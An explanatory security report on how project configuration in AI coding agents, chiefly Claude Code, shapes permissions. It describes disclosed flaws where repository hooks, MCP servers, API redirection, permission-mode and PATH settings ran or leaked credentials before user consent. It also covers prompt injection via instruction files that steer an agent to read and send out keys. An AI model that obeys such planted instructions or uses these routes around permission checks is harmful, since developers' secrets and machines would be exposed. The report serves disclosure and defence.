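# How project configuration can lead AI coding agents to leak secrets or act without permission

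## How a coding agent decides what it may do without asking

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit a software project and run commands on a computer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor. A developer starts the agent inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history, and gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a failing test. On a developer's own machine, the agent usually runs under that developer's account, so it can reach much of what the developer can, including passwords and access keys unrelated to the task.

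Coding agents ask before they do some things and refuse to do others. When they ask depends partly on files in the repository itself, collectively called project configuration: settings, instructions for the model, commands that run automatically, and definitions of extra tools. Anyone who can get a file into the repository can write some of this configuration, including a colleague, an outside contributor, or someone whose template gets copied. Vendors limit what these files can do, and they have changed the limits several times. The example here is Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in late 2026.

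### One tool call from request to execution

Claude, the model in Claude Code, produces text and cannot open a file or start a program itself. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request for Claude Code to carry out one action, such as reading a file or running a command. Claude Code performs the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text it works from when producing its next step. Anthropic describes a loop in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete.

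Suppose the task is to fix the failing test. The model might ask to read the test file, then to edit the faulty code, then to run `npm test` to see whether the edit worked. The program can stop any of these requests. Anthropic describes the following sequence of checks for developers who build on the same engine, applied here to the `npm test` request.

1. Any hooks run. A hook is a command that the program starts automatically at a set moment, and one attached to this moment can refuse the call or pass it on.
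2. The program looks for a deny rule. If one matches, the call ends here, even if a hook approved it.
3. The program looks for an ask rule. A match sends the call to a person for confirmation, including in the most permissive mode.
4. The session's permission mode applies. Some modes approve certain kinds of action at this point.
5. The program looks for an allow rule, and a match lets the call run. A few kinds of call need no rule, among them reading a file inside the project folder and running a read-only command such as `ls`.
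6. Whatever remains goes to the person at the keyboard or, in software built on the engine, to a function that answers in that person's place.

When a session in a new project is set to review every action, none of the first five checks decides whether `npm test` may run, so the developer sees a prompt. The developer can approve the command once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that this last choice writes an allow rule into a settings file, and the rule then applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. A quick approval given in the middle of other work can therefore become a standing permission. Approvals of file edits last only until the session ends.

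Because the permission mode comes before the allow rules, a short list of allowed tools does not confine an agent in `bypassPermissions`, the most permissive mode. Anthropic warns that a developer who lists only the file-reading tool but selects this mode has also approved shell commands and file edits. To block a call in that mode, the developer needs a deny rule or a hook that refuses it.

### Deny, ask and allow rules

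A rule names a tool and can narrow it with a pattern in brackets. The tool called Bash runs shell commands, the typed commands that start other programs. A small settings file could look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"]
  }
}
```

Under these rules, the model can run the tests without asking, but a person must approve each `git push`, which uploads code. The file tools will not open `.env`, where many projects keep passwords and keys.

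Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, regardless of how specific each rule is. If a deny rule covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, `aws`, an allow rule for one harmless `aws` listing command has no effect. This makes the file easier to reason about, because no allow rule anywhere can override a deny rule, though it may seem strict to people used to systems in which the narrower rule wins.

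An asterisk in a Bash rule stands for any text, including spaces, so its position determines how much the rule allows. `Bash(git log *)` allows commands that show a project's history, while `Bash(git *)` allows everything git can do, including publishing code. A space before the asterisk also matters. `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls -la` but not the unrelated program `lsof`, while `Bash(ls*)` covers both. An asterisk is riskiest before the subcommand, as in `Bash(git * main)`, because it can then stand for any subcommand and any option, including one that makes git start another program. Claude Code now warns about allow rules like this at startup. An older version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions* documentation included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample allow list, which suggests that even a careful person could easily write such a rule.

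When several commands are chained on one line, Claude Code splits the line and runs it without a prompt only if every part has approval. A deny or ask rule takes effect if it matches any part. Deny rules also apply more readily than allow rules to symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An allow rule covers a read through a link only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule needs only one of them to match. Claude Code also accepts a deny rule that uses a single asterisk to name every tool, but skips an allow rule that does the same.

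These rules are matched against the text of a command, which doesn't always show what the command will do. Some programs run other programs, so an allow rule that names one of them followed by an asterisk approves whatever comes after the name. A deny rule catches a command in the form the model usually writes, but can miss the same program started another way. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, the `.env` rule in the example blocks the built-in file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Blocking the script requires a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a command can reach.

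### Permission modes

A permission mode sets the baseline for what an agent may do without asking during a session, and the rules adjust it. The table is based on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and uses the mode names that appear in settings files.

| Mode | What runs without asking a person |
| :--- | :--- |
| `default`, shown to users as Manual | Reads, including a built-in set of read-only commands |
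| `acceptEdits` | The same, plus file edits and common file commands inside the project folder |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that a classifier approves where one is available; edits to source code normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| `auto` | Most actions, with a classifier reviewing those that are not reads or ordinary edits |
| `dontAsk` | Only what rules or hooks have approved in advance, plus reads; the program refuses everything that would have led to a prompt |
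| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything |

Deny rules apply in every mode. In `bypassPermissions` mode, ask rules still trigger a prompt, and a few other actions, such as deleting the home directory, are not automatically approved by default. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

Most people now start in `auto` mode. According to Anthropic, it has been the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, unless a setting changes that or the mode is unavailable. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions that a person would otherwise be asked to approve. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, involve infrastructure it does not recognise, or appear to stem from hostile content. Measurements of how well it does this come later in the report. In many sessions, the usual safeguard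 is therefore one model's judgement of another model's request, rather than a person's approval.

The mode also affects which rules apply. When a session enters `auto` mode, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as one for all Bash commands, and restores them when the session leaves the mode. Narrow rules stay active. `auto` mode also restricts file reads less than Manual mode does. The first time a file tool reaches outside the project folder in an interactive session, Claude Code asks whether to keep allowing such reads, and a yes covers later reads.

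A headless run is a session with no person present to answer permission requests, as in an automated build. From version 2.1.302, these runs start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen another mode. A call that needs approval fails unless a rule, a hook or other software has approved it. Teams that want unattended work to finish therefore have a reason to write broad allow rules.

### Where settings live and how they combine

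Claude Code reads the same kinds of setting from several places. User settings are in the developer's home directory and apply to every project on the machine. Shared project settings are in the repository at `.claude/settings.json`, so everyone who copies the repository receives them. Local settings, in `.claude/settings.local.json`, hold one developer's adjustments to one project, including standing approvals of shell commands. Managed settings come from an organisation's administrators. A developer can also pass settings on the command line for a single session.

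When two places set the same single value, Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives the order of priority: managed settings, the command line, local settings, shared project settings, and finally user settings. A value from the repository therefore overrides one from the developer's home directory. This makes sense for a team, because the project's conventions should apply on everybody's machine. But it also lets whoever writes the repository's file override a stranger's personal preference, and the stranger has to use the local file or the command line to restore it.

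Anthropic has limited which starting modes a repository's settings can select. They cannot start a session in `auto` or `bypassPermissions`, although they could select `bypassPermissions` until version 2.1.257. They can still select `acceptEdits` for a session that starts in a terminal. The VS Code extension ignores project settings when it picks a starting mode.

Claude Code merges the permission rules from all settings files, and no file can remove another's entry. A repository can therefore add to what the user's own settings allow. The user can restrict those added permissions only with a deny or ask rule, and a deny rule in any file overrides an allow rule in any other. Administrators can use a managed setting to make Claude Code ignore permission rules from all other sources. Managed settings override nearly everything in a project file, though it has been disputed how complete that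 protection is in practice.

In an interactive session, Claude Code doesn't apply a project's allow rules until the user has accepted the folder as trusted, so a freshly copied repository can't add them at once. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because those only restrict the agent. Allow rules in the local file normally don't have to wait for this approval, since the file belongs to the user. But if git tracks the local file, it may have arrived with the repository, so Claude Code treats it like the shared file.

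### Hooks, MCP servers and the folder trust prompt

Hooks are the first check on a tool call, and security teams use them to inspect the full text of a command and refuse it with more care than a pattern allows. Claude Code also runs hooks at other moments, and the model doesn't control whether they run. A repository can define hooks in its shared settings, in which case Claude Code runs the repository's code on the developer's machine with no tool call for a permission rule to match. Anthropic notes that switching hooks off in user settings is not enough for a headless run in somebody else's repository, because the project's settings take precedence and can switch them on again. The developer has to pass the setting on the command line.

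An MCP server is a program or online service that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. One server might search a company's issue tracker, and another might control a web browser. A local server runs on the user's own machine, so starting it runs code there before the model calls any of its tools. A project lists its servers in a file named `.mcp.json`. Anthropic gives these servers a separate approval prompt from the one for the folder, but it does not appear in some kinds of session. Anthropic also lists settings that approve a project's servers in advance, either by name or all at once. It checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its public directory, but it does not audit the security of any MCP server.

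An agent or editor shows a folder trust prompt before it applies a project's configuration. Claude Code shows the prompt when a user starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder, and lists the allow rules and extra directories that the project would activate. Accepting it inside a repository covers the whole repository except for other repositories nested within it. The prompt never appears in a headless run. Project allow rules stay inactive there unless someone has trusted that exact folder, but some other repository content still takes effect. Anthropic advises deciding beforehand what an unfamiliar project may run. Vendors and security researchers have argued at length about what exactly a user authorises by accepting the prompt.

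Gemini CLI has a similar trust check, but Google's *Trusted Folders* describes it as off by default. If the user turns it on and declines to trust a folder, Gemini CLI opens the folder in a restricted mode, in which it ignores the project's settings and `.env` files, connects to no MCP servers, and prompts before using any tool, even those the user has approved globally. The trust dialog also flags dangerous settings, such as ones that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. A headless run in an untrusted folder stops with an error unless the operator has told Gemini CLI to skip the check. In the same situation, Claude Code keeps running with part of the configuration inactive, which is more convenient but requires the operator to know more.

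The remaining agents combined the same controls differently in their 2025 releases. OpenAI's Codex had one setting for when it asked for approval and another for what a command could access. GitHub Copilot's agent mode in VS Code relied on the editor's trust prompt and on editor settings that could approve tools in advance. Cursor, which is based on VS Code, let users list commands that could run automatically.

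### What the program enforces and what the model is merely told

Besides settings, project configuration includes instruction files, whose text goes into the model's context as guidance. Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`, several other agents use `AGENTS.md`, and Cursor has rules files. A typical file describes how to build the project, which coding style to follow and which folders to leave alone.

Permission rules and instruction files work differently, and every case in the later sections depends on the difference. In Anthropic's words, "Permission rules are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model." A deny rule on `git push` stops a matching command whatever the model has read or concluded. A line in `CLAUDE.md` that forbids pushing makes the model less likely to try, but doesn't block the push if it does. Likewise, writing in an instruction file that the agent has permission for everything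 doesn't add an allow rule or change the permission mode.

In auto mode, a classifier takes account of boundaries that the user states in conversation. If the user asks the agent not to push, for example, the classifier blocks pushes. Anthropic warns that these boundaries are not stored as rules and can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation, so it recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee. The classifier does not receive the results of tool calls, so hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly, but it does read the instruction file `CLAUDE.md`.

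Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions, steering it against its user's interests. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs commands hidden in what should be plain data. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make a model misbehave. He attributes prompt injection to the fact that a model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and cannot reliably tell how much authority each part deserves. If a web page contains a command, the model may carry it out.

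A model is supposed to obey an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md`, whereas it should treat a web page only as material to work on. If the instruction file's author is hostile, a model that follows it is still doing what the product was designed to do. Better recognition of commands that appear where they don't belong, such as in web pages, would therefore not fully solve the problem. The model would also have to judge whether its user would want an instruction in the right place to be followed.

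Even so, a hostile instruction can do little on its own. Suppose an instruction file contains an instruction to send the contents of a key file to an outside address. The model has to request the read and then the transmission, and both requests pass through the checks described above. In Manual mode, the read may happen without a prompt if the key is inside the project folder. The transmission should produce a prompt, because commands that fetch from or send to the network are not approved by default. The attack can still succeed if an allow rule already covers the command, the user approves the prompt without reading it, or the data leaves through an unguarded tool. In auto mode, it can also succeed if the classifier misjudges the request.

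Settings and instructions are best read together. A project that downloads test data can reasonably have an allow rule for a network command, and an instruction file can reasonably include a sentence about reading a configuration value. The combination may still cause harm, and an inspector who checks each file separately could pass both.

### Secrets, ways out, and Willison's three conditions

A secret source is any place from which an agent can read a credential. A developer's machine has many, and few were set up with agents in mind. Key files and `.env` files are the obvious ones. Environment variables, named values that a program inherits from the session that started it, often hold access tokens, and a command can retrieve the contents of a password store.

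An outbound channel is any action that can carry data off the machine. Some, such as `git push` or an upload, are meant to send data. Others send it as a side effect, as when requesting a web page transmits its address, which can contain text. Willison also lists loading an image and offering the user a link to click, and calls the possibilities "almost limitless". On Windows, even looking up a file on a network share can send the user's credentials to the computer that hosts it. Anthropic gives such reads a separate check that an allow rule does not satisfy.

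Exfiltration is moving data to a party not entitled to it. Whether a recipient is entitled to data is hard to check automatically, because agents have good reasons to use credentials. By default, auto mode lets them read `.env` and send credentials to the service they belong to. A theft can use the same file and network tool but send the credentials to a different address.

In June 2025, Willison argued that three ordinary capabilities are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out, even if no single tool has a flaw. One of his examples is an MCP server for GitHub that provided all three. It could read private repositories, read public issues that anyone can write, and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that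 other people can see.

From the start, a coding agent can usually read private data, including source code and any secrets the account can reach, and send it out through the shell. It also takes in untrusted content from every dependency and bug report, and from the project configuration of any repository the developer did not write. A warning about this combination applies to nearly every useful coding agent, so it is more useful for deciding where to put a defence than for choosing between agents. Willison is sceptical of products that promise to detect hostile text, because a determined attacker can still use the 5% of attacks that a 95% effective filter misses. He argues for removing one of the capabilities altogether.

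Commenting in June 2026 on a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests, Willison calls the outbound channel by far the easiest of the three parts of the lethal trifecta to restrict without making the system much less useful (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). He prefers deterministic restrictions, with no model involved in the decision. For a coding agent, that would mean network limits in a sandbox, backed by deny rules on network commands. An allow rule for one of those commands gives data a way out and removes the prompt at which a person might have noticed it leaving. In Claude Code, such a rule can come from the repository's own settings file once the user has accepted the folder.

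## Claude Code project files that acted before the user agreed

Claude Code now holds back most of what a repository's settings can add until the user accepts the folder, but in 2025 it did so less consistently. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found and reported to Anthropic between July and October 2025. Each let a project's files run commands, or send out a credential, without the approval a developer would have expected to give. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth flaw with a similar cause. It has fixed all four and issued an advisory for each.

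In Check Point's three cases, Claude Code acted on a configuration file while starting up, without involving the model, so there was no tool call for a permission rule to stop. Downloading the repository had no effect until the developer started Claude Code inside its folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu suggest that a hostile file could reach a developer through a pull request that also contains useful code, a public project built as bait, or a colleague's compromised account. They argue that reviewers tend to regard configuration as metadata and check it less carefully than code.

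### Hooks that ran after an incomplete warning

Hooks were new to Claude Code when Check Point examined them. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* listed them for use before or after a tool runs. A team might use one to reformat each file after an edit, or to block changes to production files. Keeping the hook in the repository gives every team member the same behaviour.

Donenfeld and Vanunu added a hook to a project's settings to open the calculator when a session started. Researchers often open the calculator to show harmlessly that they could have run any program. When Donenfeld and Vanunu started Claude Code, it displayed the prompt "Do you trust the files in this folder?" The text below included a warning about reading files and mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". They took this to mean that another prompt would appear before anything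 ran, because Claude Code normally requests approval before running a shell command.

They chose "Yes, proceed", and the calculator opened immediately without a second prompt. The session looked normal. In another demonstration, they used a hook to gain remote control of the machine.

GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's advisory, in which the company accepts that the warning "did not properly document" what choosing "Yes, proceed" would allow. The database entry rates the problem's severity 8.8 out of 10. In version 1.0.87, Anthropic made the warning clearer but did not add a separate approval for hooks. A clearer warning helps developers who read it and are willing to refuse, but it does little for those who accept every folder out of habit.

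### MCP servers that the project approved for itself

The new warning also covered MCP servers, stating that Claude Code might execute commands listed in the project's `.mcp.json`. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this would make it much harder to persuade a user to accept a malicious project, so they looked for a way to run a command without the user's consent.

Two settings, `enableAllProjectMcpServers` and `enabledMcpjsonServers`, approve a project's MCP servers in advance. With either one, a new team member could get the project's database or GitHub tools without setting them up by hand. But the repository's own `.claude/settings.json` could contain these settings, so whoever wrote the project could define a server and also give the approval that should have come from the user.

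For the test, the researchers defined a fake server whose start command opened the calculator, and they approved the server in the project's settings. The calculator appeared on top of the trust prompt before anyone had answered it, so refusing to trust the folder could not have prevented the command from running.

Anthropic called this a bug. The advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) attributes it to how the startup trust dialog was implemented and doesn't mention MCP, so the details of how it worked come from Check Point. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) gives 1.0.111 as the fixed version. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, MCP servers can no longer start before the user approves, even if the project's settings approve them in advance.

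An assessment attached to MITRE's record lists exploitation as "none". It dates from 3 October 2025, the day the CVE was published, so it does not cover later attacks.

### A project setting that redirected API traffic

Settings files can also define environment variables for a Claude Code session. One of them, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, sets the address to which Claude Code sends model requests. Companies use it to route traffic through their own gateway or proxy. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that a value in a settings file replaces one from the user's shell. Setting the correct address in the shell therefore doesn't protect a developer if Claude Code applies a project file with a different address.

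Donenfeld and Vanunu found the flaw while trying to watch Claude Code's traffic. They used the variable to send its requests through an interception tool on their own machine and saw several arrive before answering the trust prompt. The requests appeared to contain file names from the repository and recent commit messages, and each included the researchers' full API key.

An attacker could have put their own server's address in a project's settings and received a developer's API key as soon as the developer started Claude Code there. The developer would have seen an ordinary trust prompt, but Claude Code would have sent the key before they could decline. Deny rules on network commands would not have stopped this, because Claude Code sent the key over its own connection, which should have gone to Anthropic's servers.

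Donenfeld and Vanunu write that Claude Code now defers all network operations until the user explicitly consents. Anthropic's advisory, as it appears in GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), describes the premature requests but not the change that stopped them. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds only that version 2.0.65 contains a patch. Neither record indicates that Anthropic stopped repositories from setting the address.

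Later tests suggest that the fix was incomplete. Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) reports tests from July 2026 on versions up to 2.1.220. The company agrees that the fix put the prompt first, but found that Claude Code still used a project's address in folders the user had already accepted and in headless runs, where no prompt appears. Anthropic rated the company's report "Informative".

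Anthropic's *Settings reference* is consistent with those results. It states that most environment variables from a project take effect after the user trusts the folder, or at startup in a headless run. It lists many variables that a repository can't set, but `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` is not among them. Anthropic most likely changed when a project's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` takes effect in an interactive session. Check Point's description of the fix is accurate for those sessions but too broad for headless runs.

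Checkmarx's *Last Week in AppSec for 26. February 2026* (2026) wrongly labels CVE-2026-21852 as an MCP flaw. The NIST record describes redirected API requests.

### What a stolen key could open

Anyone holding a stolen API key can run Claude at the owner's expense. Donenfeld and Vanunu found a more serious risk in Workspaces, a feature that lets a team organise its API keys and share stored files. Because the files belong to the workspace rather than to the key used to upload them, one developer's key can give access to files that colleagues uploaded.

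Donenfeld and Vanunu created a workspace with two keys and uploaded a file. A direct download failed, because Anthropic allows downloads only of files that skills or its code execution tool have created. But someone with a key could have Claude read the file and produce a copy, which the restriction didn't cover. The researchers downloaded the copy and confirmed that it matched the original.

They describe the restriction as an architectural choice and not a security boundary, because a developer who can upload a file usually has the original. That assumption fails when a thief has the key. The thief could also delete the team's files, add misleading ones, fill the 100 GB storage allowance or use up the account's credit.

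GitHub, which scored the CVE, rated its severity 5.3 out of 10, based partly on a low loss of confidentiality and no effect on systems beyond the vulnerable one. That rating may be reasonable for a developer working alone with no stored files, who would mainly face unexpected charges and the exposure of some project details. It looks too low for a team that keeps confidential documents in a workspace.

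Donenfeld and Vanunu contrast this shared exposure with the hook and MCP flaws, which compromised only one developer's machine. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because a command running under the developer's account could often find the same key and send it out.

Developers who sign in with a Claude account would lose a sign-in token instead. Backslash Security found that the token it captured had permissions to run the model, upload files and open Claude Code sessions as the user, but not to create API keys. The company advises replacing credentials on suspicion alone, since the redirected session looks normal on screen. Updating Claude Code prevents the original leak from recurring but doesn't invalidate a stolen key.

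### Disclosure timeline

The dates below come from Donenfeld and Vanunu, and the version numbers from the vulnerability records.

| Flaw | Reported | Fix in place | Advisory or CVE published | Fixed version |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Project hooks, GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 | 1.0.87 |
| Project MCP servers, CVE-2025-59536 | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 1.0.111 |
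| Redirected API traffic, CVE-2026-21852 | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 2.0.65 |

Anthropic took 36 days to fix the hook warning, 19 days to fix the MCP flaw and 61 days to fix the redirection. Installations with automatic updates received the fixes. Check Point published its full account on 25 February 2026, about two months after the last fix.

Check Point reported the MCP flaw five days after Anthropic published the hook advisory, and the redirection flaw 25 days after the MCP CVE. All three flaws involved the same project settings file. Each fix addressed the reported setting, but other settings in the file could still take effect before the user agreed.

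### A permission mode that removed the trust prompt

CVE-2026-33068 involved `permissions.defaultMode`, which sets the mode a new session starts in. A team might use it to start everyone in `plan` mode, but at the time a project could also set it to `bypassPermissions`.

According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code versions before 2.1.53 determined the permission mode, taking the project's settings into account, before deciding whether to show the trust prompt. If the project chose `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code silently skipped the prompt the first time the user opened the folder. The session then started in the most permissive mode, and the user had no chance to refuse. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* credits the report to Cantina, not Check Point.

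The developer Blake Crosley argues in *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* that the trust check let a folder through if bypass mode was on, no matter who had turned it on. He bases this on the advisory and his own analysis of how Claude Code behaves. Skipping the prompt can make sense when the user has chosen bypass mode, but here the setting came from the repository that the user had not yet agreed to trust.

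Crosley writes that the file had already given the attacker shell access by the time the prompt should have appeared. Anthropic is more cautious, saying in the advisory text reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-MMGP-WC2J-QCV7* (2026) that the flaw made it "easier" for a hostile repository to get tools to run without explicit consent. The permission mode doesn't run commands by itself, so the model still had to request a harmful action, perhaps because of a hostile instruction elsewhere in the project. In this mode, that action would probably have run without a prompt.

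Claude Code version 2.1.53 fixed the flaw by showing the trust prompt before processing permission settings from the repository, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-33068*.

### Obeying a file before accepting its source

In an interactive session, the safe order is for the program to first identify the folder and check a record outside the repository to see whether the user has accepted it. If not, the program prompts the user and applies the project's settings only after they accept.

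The MCP, redirection and permission-mode flaws all broke this order, because Claude Code applied a project setting before the user had accepted the project. In the permission-mode case, that setting controlled whether Claude Code asked at all. In the hook case, Claude Code did wait for an answer, but its question didn't make clear that accepting would let the hook run, so the user hadn't knowingly agreed to it.

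Vulnerability databases make this connection hard to see because they file the flaws under different categories. They list the hook and MCP flaws under code injection, as in NIST's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), and the redirection flaw under insufficiently protected credentials. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-33068*, from the Dutch national cyber security centre, files the permission-mode flaw under "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision". That category comes closest to describing the error the flaws share, but a defender who searched for it would miss the other three.

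Similar errors have involved files other than Claude Code's settings. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.39 that affected machines with version 3.0 or later of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. Code in a project's Yarn plugins could run before the user accepted the trust prompt. Delaying Claude Code's settings until then would not be enough to prevent this, because other programs can have their own project configuration.

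A later flaw, CVE-2026-40068, affected how Claude Code checked whether the user had already trusted a folder. Git allows several working copies, called worktrees, to share one repository, and it uses a small file to point to the shared data. According to GCVE's *Claude Code*, versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 relied on this file for the trust check but did not validate its contents. A malicious repository could point the file to a folder the user had trusted, and Claude Code would then skip the trust prompt and run the project's hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's path. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84.

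Crosley proposes that the program read nothing inside a repository until the user has accepted it. The decision would depend only on the folder's path, the user's answer and a record kept outside the repository. This would have prevented both the worktree flaw and the errors involving settings. However, the user would see only a general warning, because the program must read the project's files to list the permissions the project requests. A program can safely read a file to display its contents, provided that nothing in the file changes what the program does next.

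Anthropic has chosen a less strict approach. At startup, Claude Code applies a project's deny and ask rules, along with certain environment variables that Anthropic classifies as safe, including those for model selection and timeouts. This is convenient for teams, but each exception is safe only if Anthropic judged the setting correctly.

Claude Code ignores the repository's value for some settings, even after the user trusts the folder. These include variables that control where Claude Code stores its files and others that can export the contents of a session. Most of them still worked from project files before version 2.1.251. Making a setting wait for trust protects developers who would refuse the folder, while ignoring it also protects those who accept without looking closely. Claude Code now ignores `bypassPermissions` when a project sets it, but when Backslash Security tested `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`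 in July 2026, project files could still control where the user's credential was sent once the user accepted the folder.

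## What accepting a folder trust prompt authorises

After fixes in 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code mostly waited for the user to accept a folder before acting on the folder's configuration. The fixes did not settle what the user authorises by accepting. In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI argued that developers could not know what they were agreeing to, because the prompt no longer included that information. Anthropic replied that trusting a folder means consenting to its whole configuration.

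### Four agents that start a project's servers on trust

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) began with Claude Code 2.1.129. The researcher Rony Utevsky prepared a repository that defined an MCP server and included project settings to approve it, the same two Check Point had used the year before. This time Claude Code showed the trust prompt first. Once the user accepted, it started the server without the separate approval it normally requests for a project's servers.

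The server started without any action by the model and ran as an ordinary program under the user's account, outside any sandbox. It could read SSH keys, cloud credentials and the source code of other projects. Adversa AI also describes a slower method, in which the project's allow rules approve one of the server's tools in advance. This method requires the model to call the tool, but the call triggers no prompt.

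Anthropic declined the report, and Adversa AI then tried three other command-line agents: Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four agents started a project's servers as soon as the user trusted the folder, and all four preselected the option to trust it, so the user only had to press Enter. Adversa AI recorded in May 2026 that the agents differed in how much information their prompts showed the user.

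| Agent | Prompt mentions MCP servers | Prompt names each server | Answer already selected |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code | No | No | "Yes, I trust this folder" |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI's trust prompt is the most informative of the four because the tool scans the folder before asking. Google calls this scan the discovery phase, and its results cover custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and any project settings that override the user's own. But users who have never turned on Gemini CLI's trust check don't see this prompt.

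Adversa AI concluded that it had found a convention shared by several products, and reasoned that a convention, unlike a vulnerability, cannot be reported to a vendor. TrustFall includes Adversa AI's account of Anthropic's position but no response from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

### Anthropic's reply and the question of informed consent

Anthropic's security team considered the report outside its threat model. The team treats the trust prompt as the security boundary for all project configuration, and holds that a user who chooses "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to everything in `.mcp.json` and `.claude/settings.json`. On this view, the MCP flaw that Check Point reported violated the boundary because the server started before the prompt, but a server that starts afterwards is expected behaviour.

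Adversa AI complains that users were agreeing to something the prompt did not describe, though it doesn't contest the boundary Anthropic set. Before version 2.1, the prompt warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code and let users trust the folder while leaving its MCP servers off. Version 2.1 replaced this with "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a line saying that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". Anthropic had fixed the hook flaw in August 2025 by making the prompt clearer, so the new wording undid at least part of that fix.

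Users can tell from the word "execute" that code may run, but "here" suggests that its effects stay in the folder, and an MCP server has no such limit. Adversa AI argues that a reasonable person takes the question to be about the code inside the folder and doesn't expect a program to start with access to everything outside it.

Anthropic's view has some merit. A developer who runs a project's tests or installs its dependencies also gives the project's code full access to their account, and nobody expects a separate warning each time. Someone who was going to do that anyway loses little by trusting the folder first. But another developer might open an unfamiliar project to have the agent check whether it looks safe, and the server is already running before they can ask. The missing detail matters a great deal to this developer, and the pre-2.1 prompt had an option that suited them.

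Adversa AI also pointed to an inconsistency in Claude Code's settings. At the time, a project that set `bypassPermissions` triggered a second warning in red, with "No, exit" selected by default. Claude Code ignored several other risky settings in project files, including one that would have suppressed a warning about dangerous modes. Neither safeguard applied to the settings that approve MCP servers, although a server can do harm without the model doing anything. Anthropic answered that the two kinds of setting operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning was an extra layer of defence on one of them. This explains why Anthropic doesn't regard the gap as a vulnerability, but not why users should get a specific warning about the first risk and a general one about the second.

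Adversa AI proposed that Claude Code accept server approvals and "allow" rules only from outside the repository, and that it ask about each new server separately, with refusal as the default. Adversa AI also says that nobody has a legitimate reason to commit these settings to git, which goes too far, since a team may want every member to get its database tool automatically. But its alternative, in which each member opts in once through user settings, would be little extra work for such a team.

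### Programs that ran before the developer typed anything

Datadog Security Labs, the security research team at the monitoring company Datadog, published *Before the first prompt* on 3 August 2026. It examines what else can run after a developer trusts a folder but before they make their first request, and describes one way this can happen in Codex and another in Claude Code. A companion diagram, *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, gives the tested versions as Codex CLI 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185, both on macOS.

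The Codex route resembled TrustFall. A project can define MCP servers in `.codex/config.toml`, and Codex started the researchers' server when they opened the trusted project, before they sent a request or called any of the server's tools. By then, Codex required the project to be trusted before it loaded this file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) describes versions up to 0.23.0 loading it without confirmation.

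In Claude Code, the researchers' project settings changed PATH, the environment variable that determines where the computer looks for a program when given only its name. This required neither a hook nor an MCP server. Claude Code runs git by name during start-up to collect information about the repository, so it found and ran a program called git that the researchers had stored in the project. That program could pass the request to the real git, so the session could continue normally.

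No permission rule applied to either test because the model had made no tool call. The Claude Code result is hard to fix by listing dangerous variables. As Datadog Security Labs observes, any program can treat a variable as an instruction to run something, so the list will always be incomplete. Anthropic's list of variables that a project cannot set blocks known attacks, but the next tool a developer installs may run commands from a variable that is not on the list.

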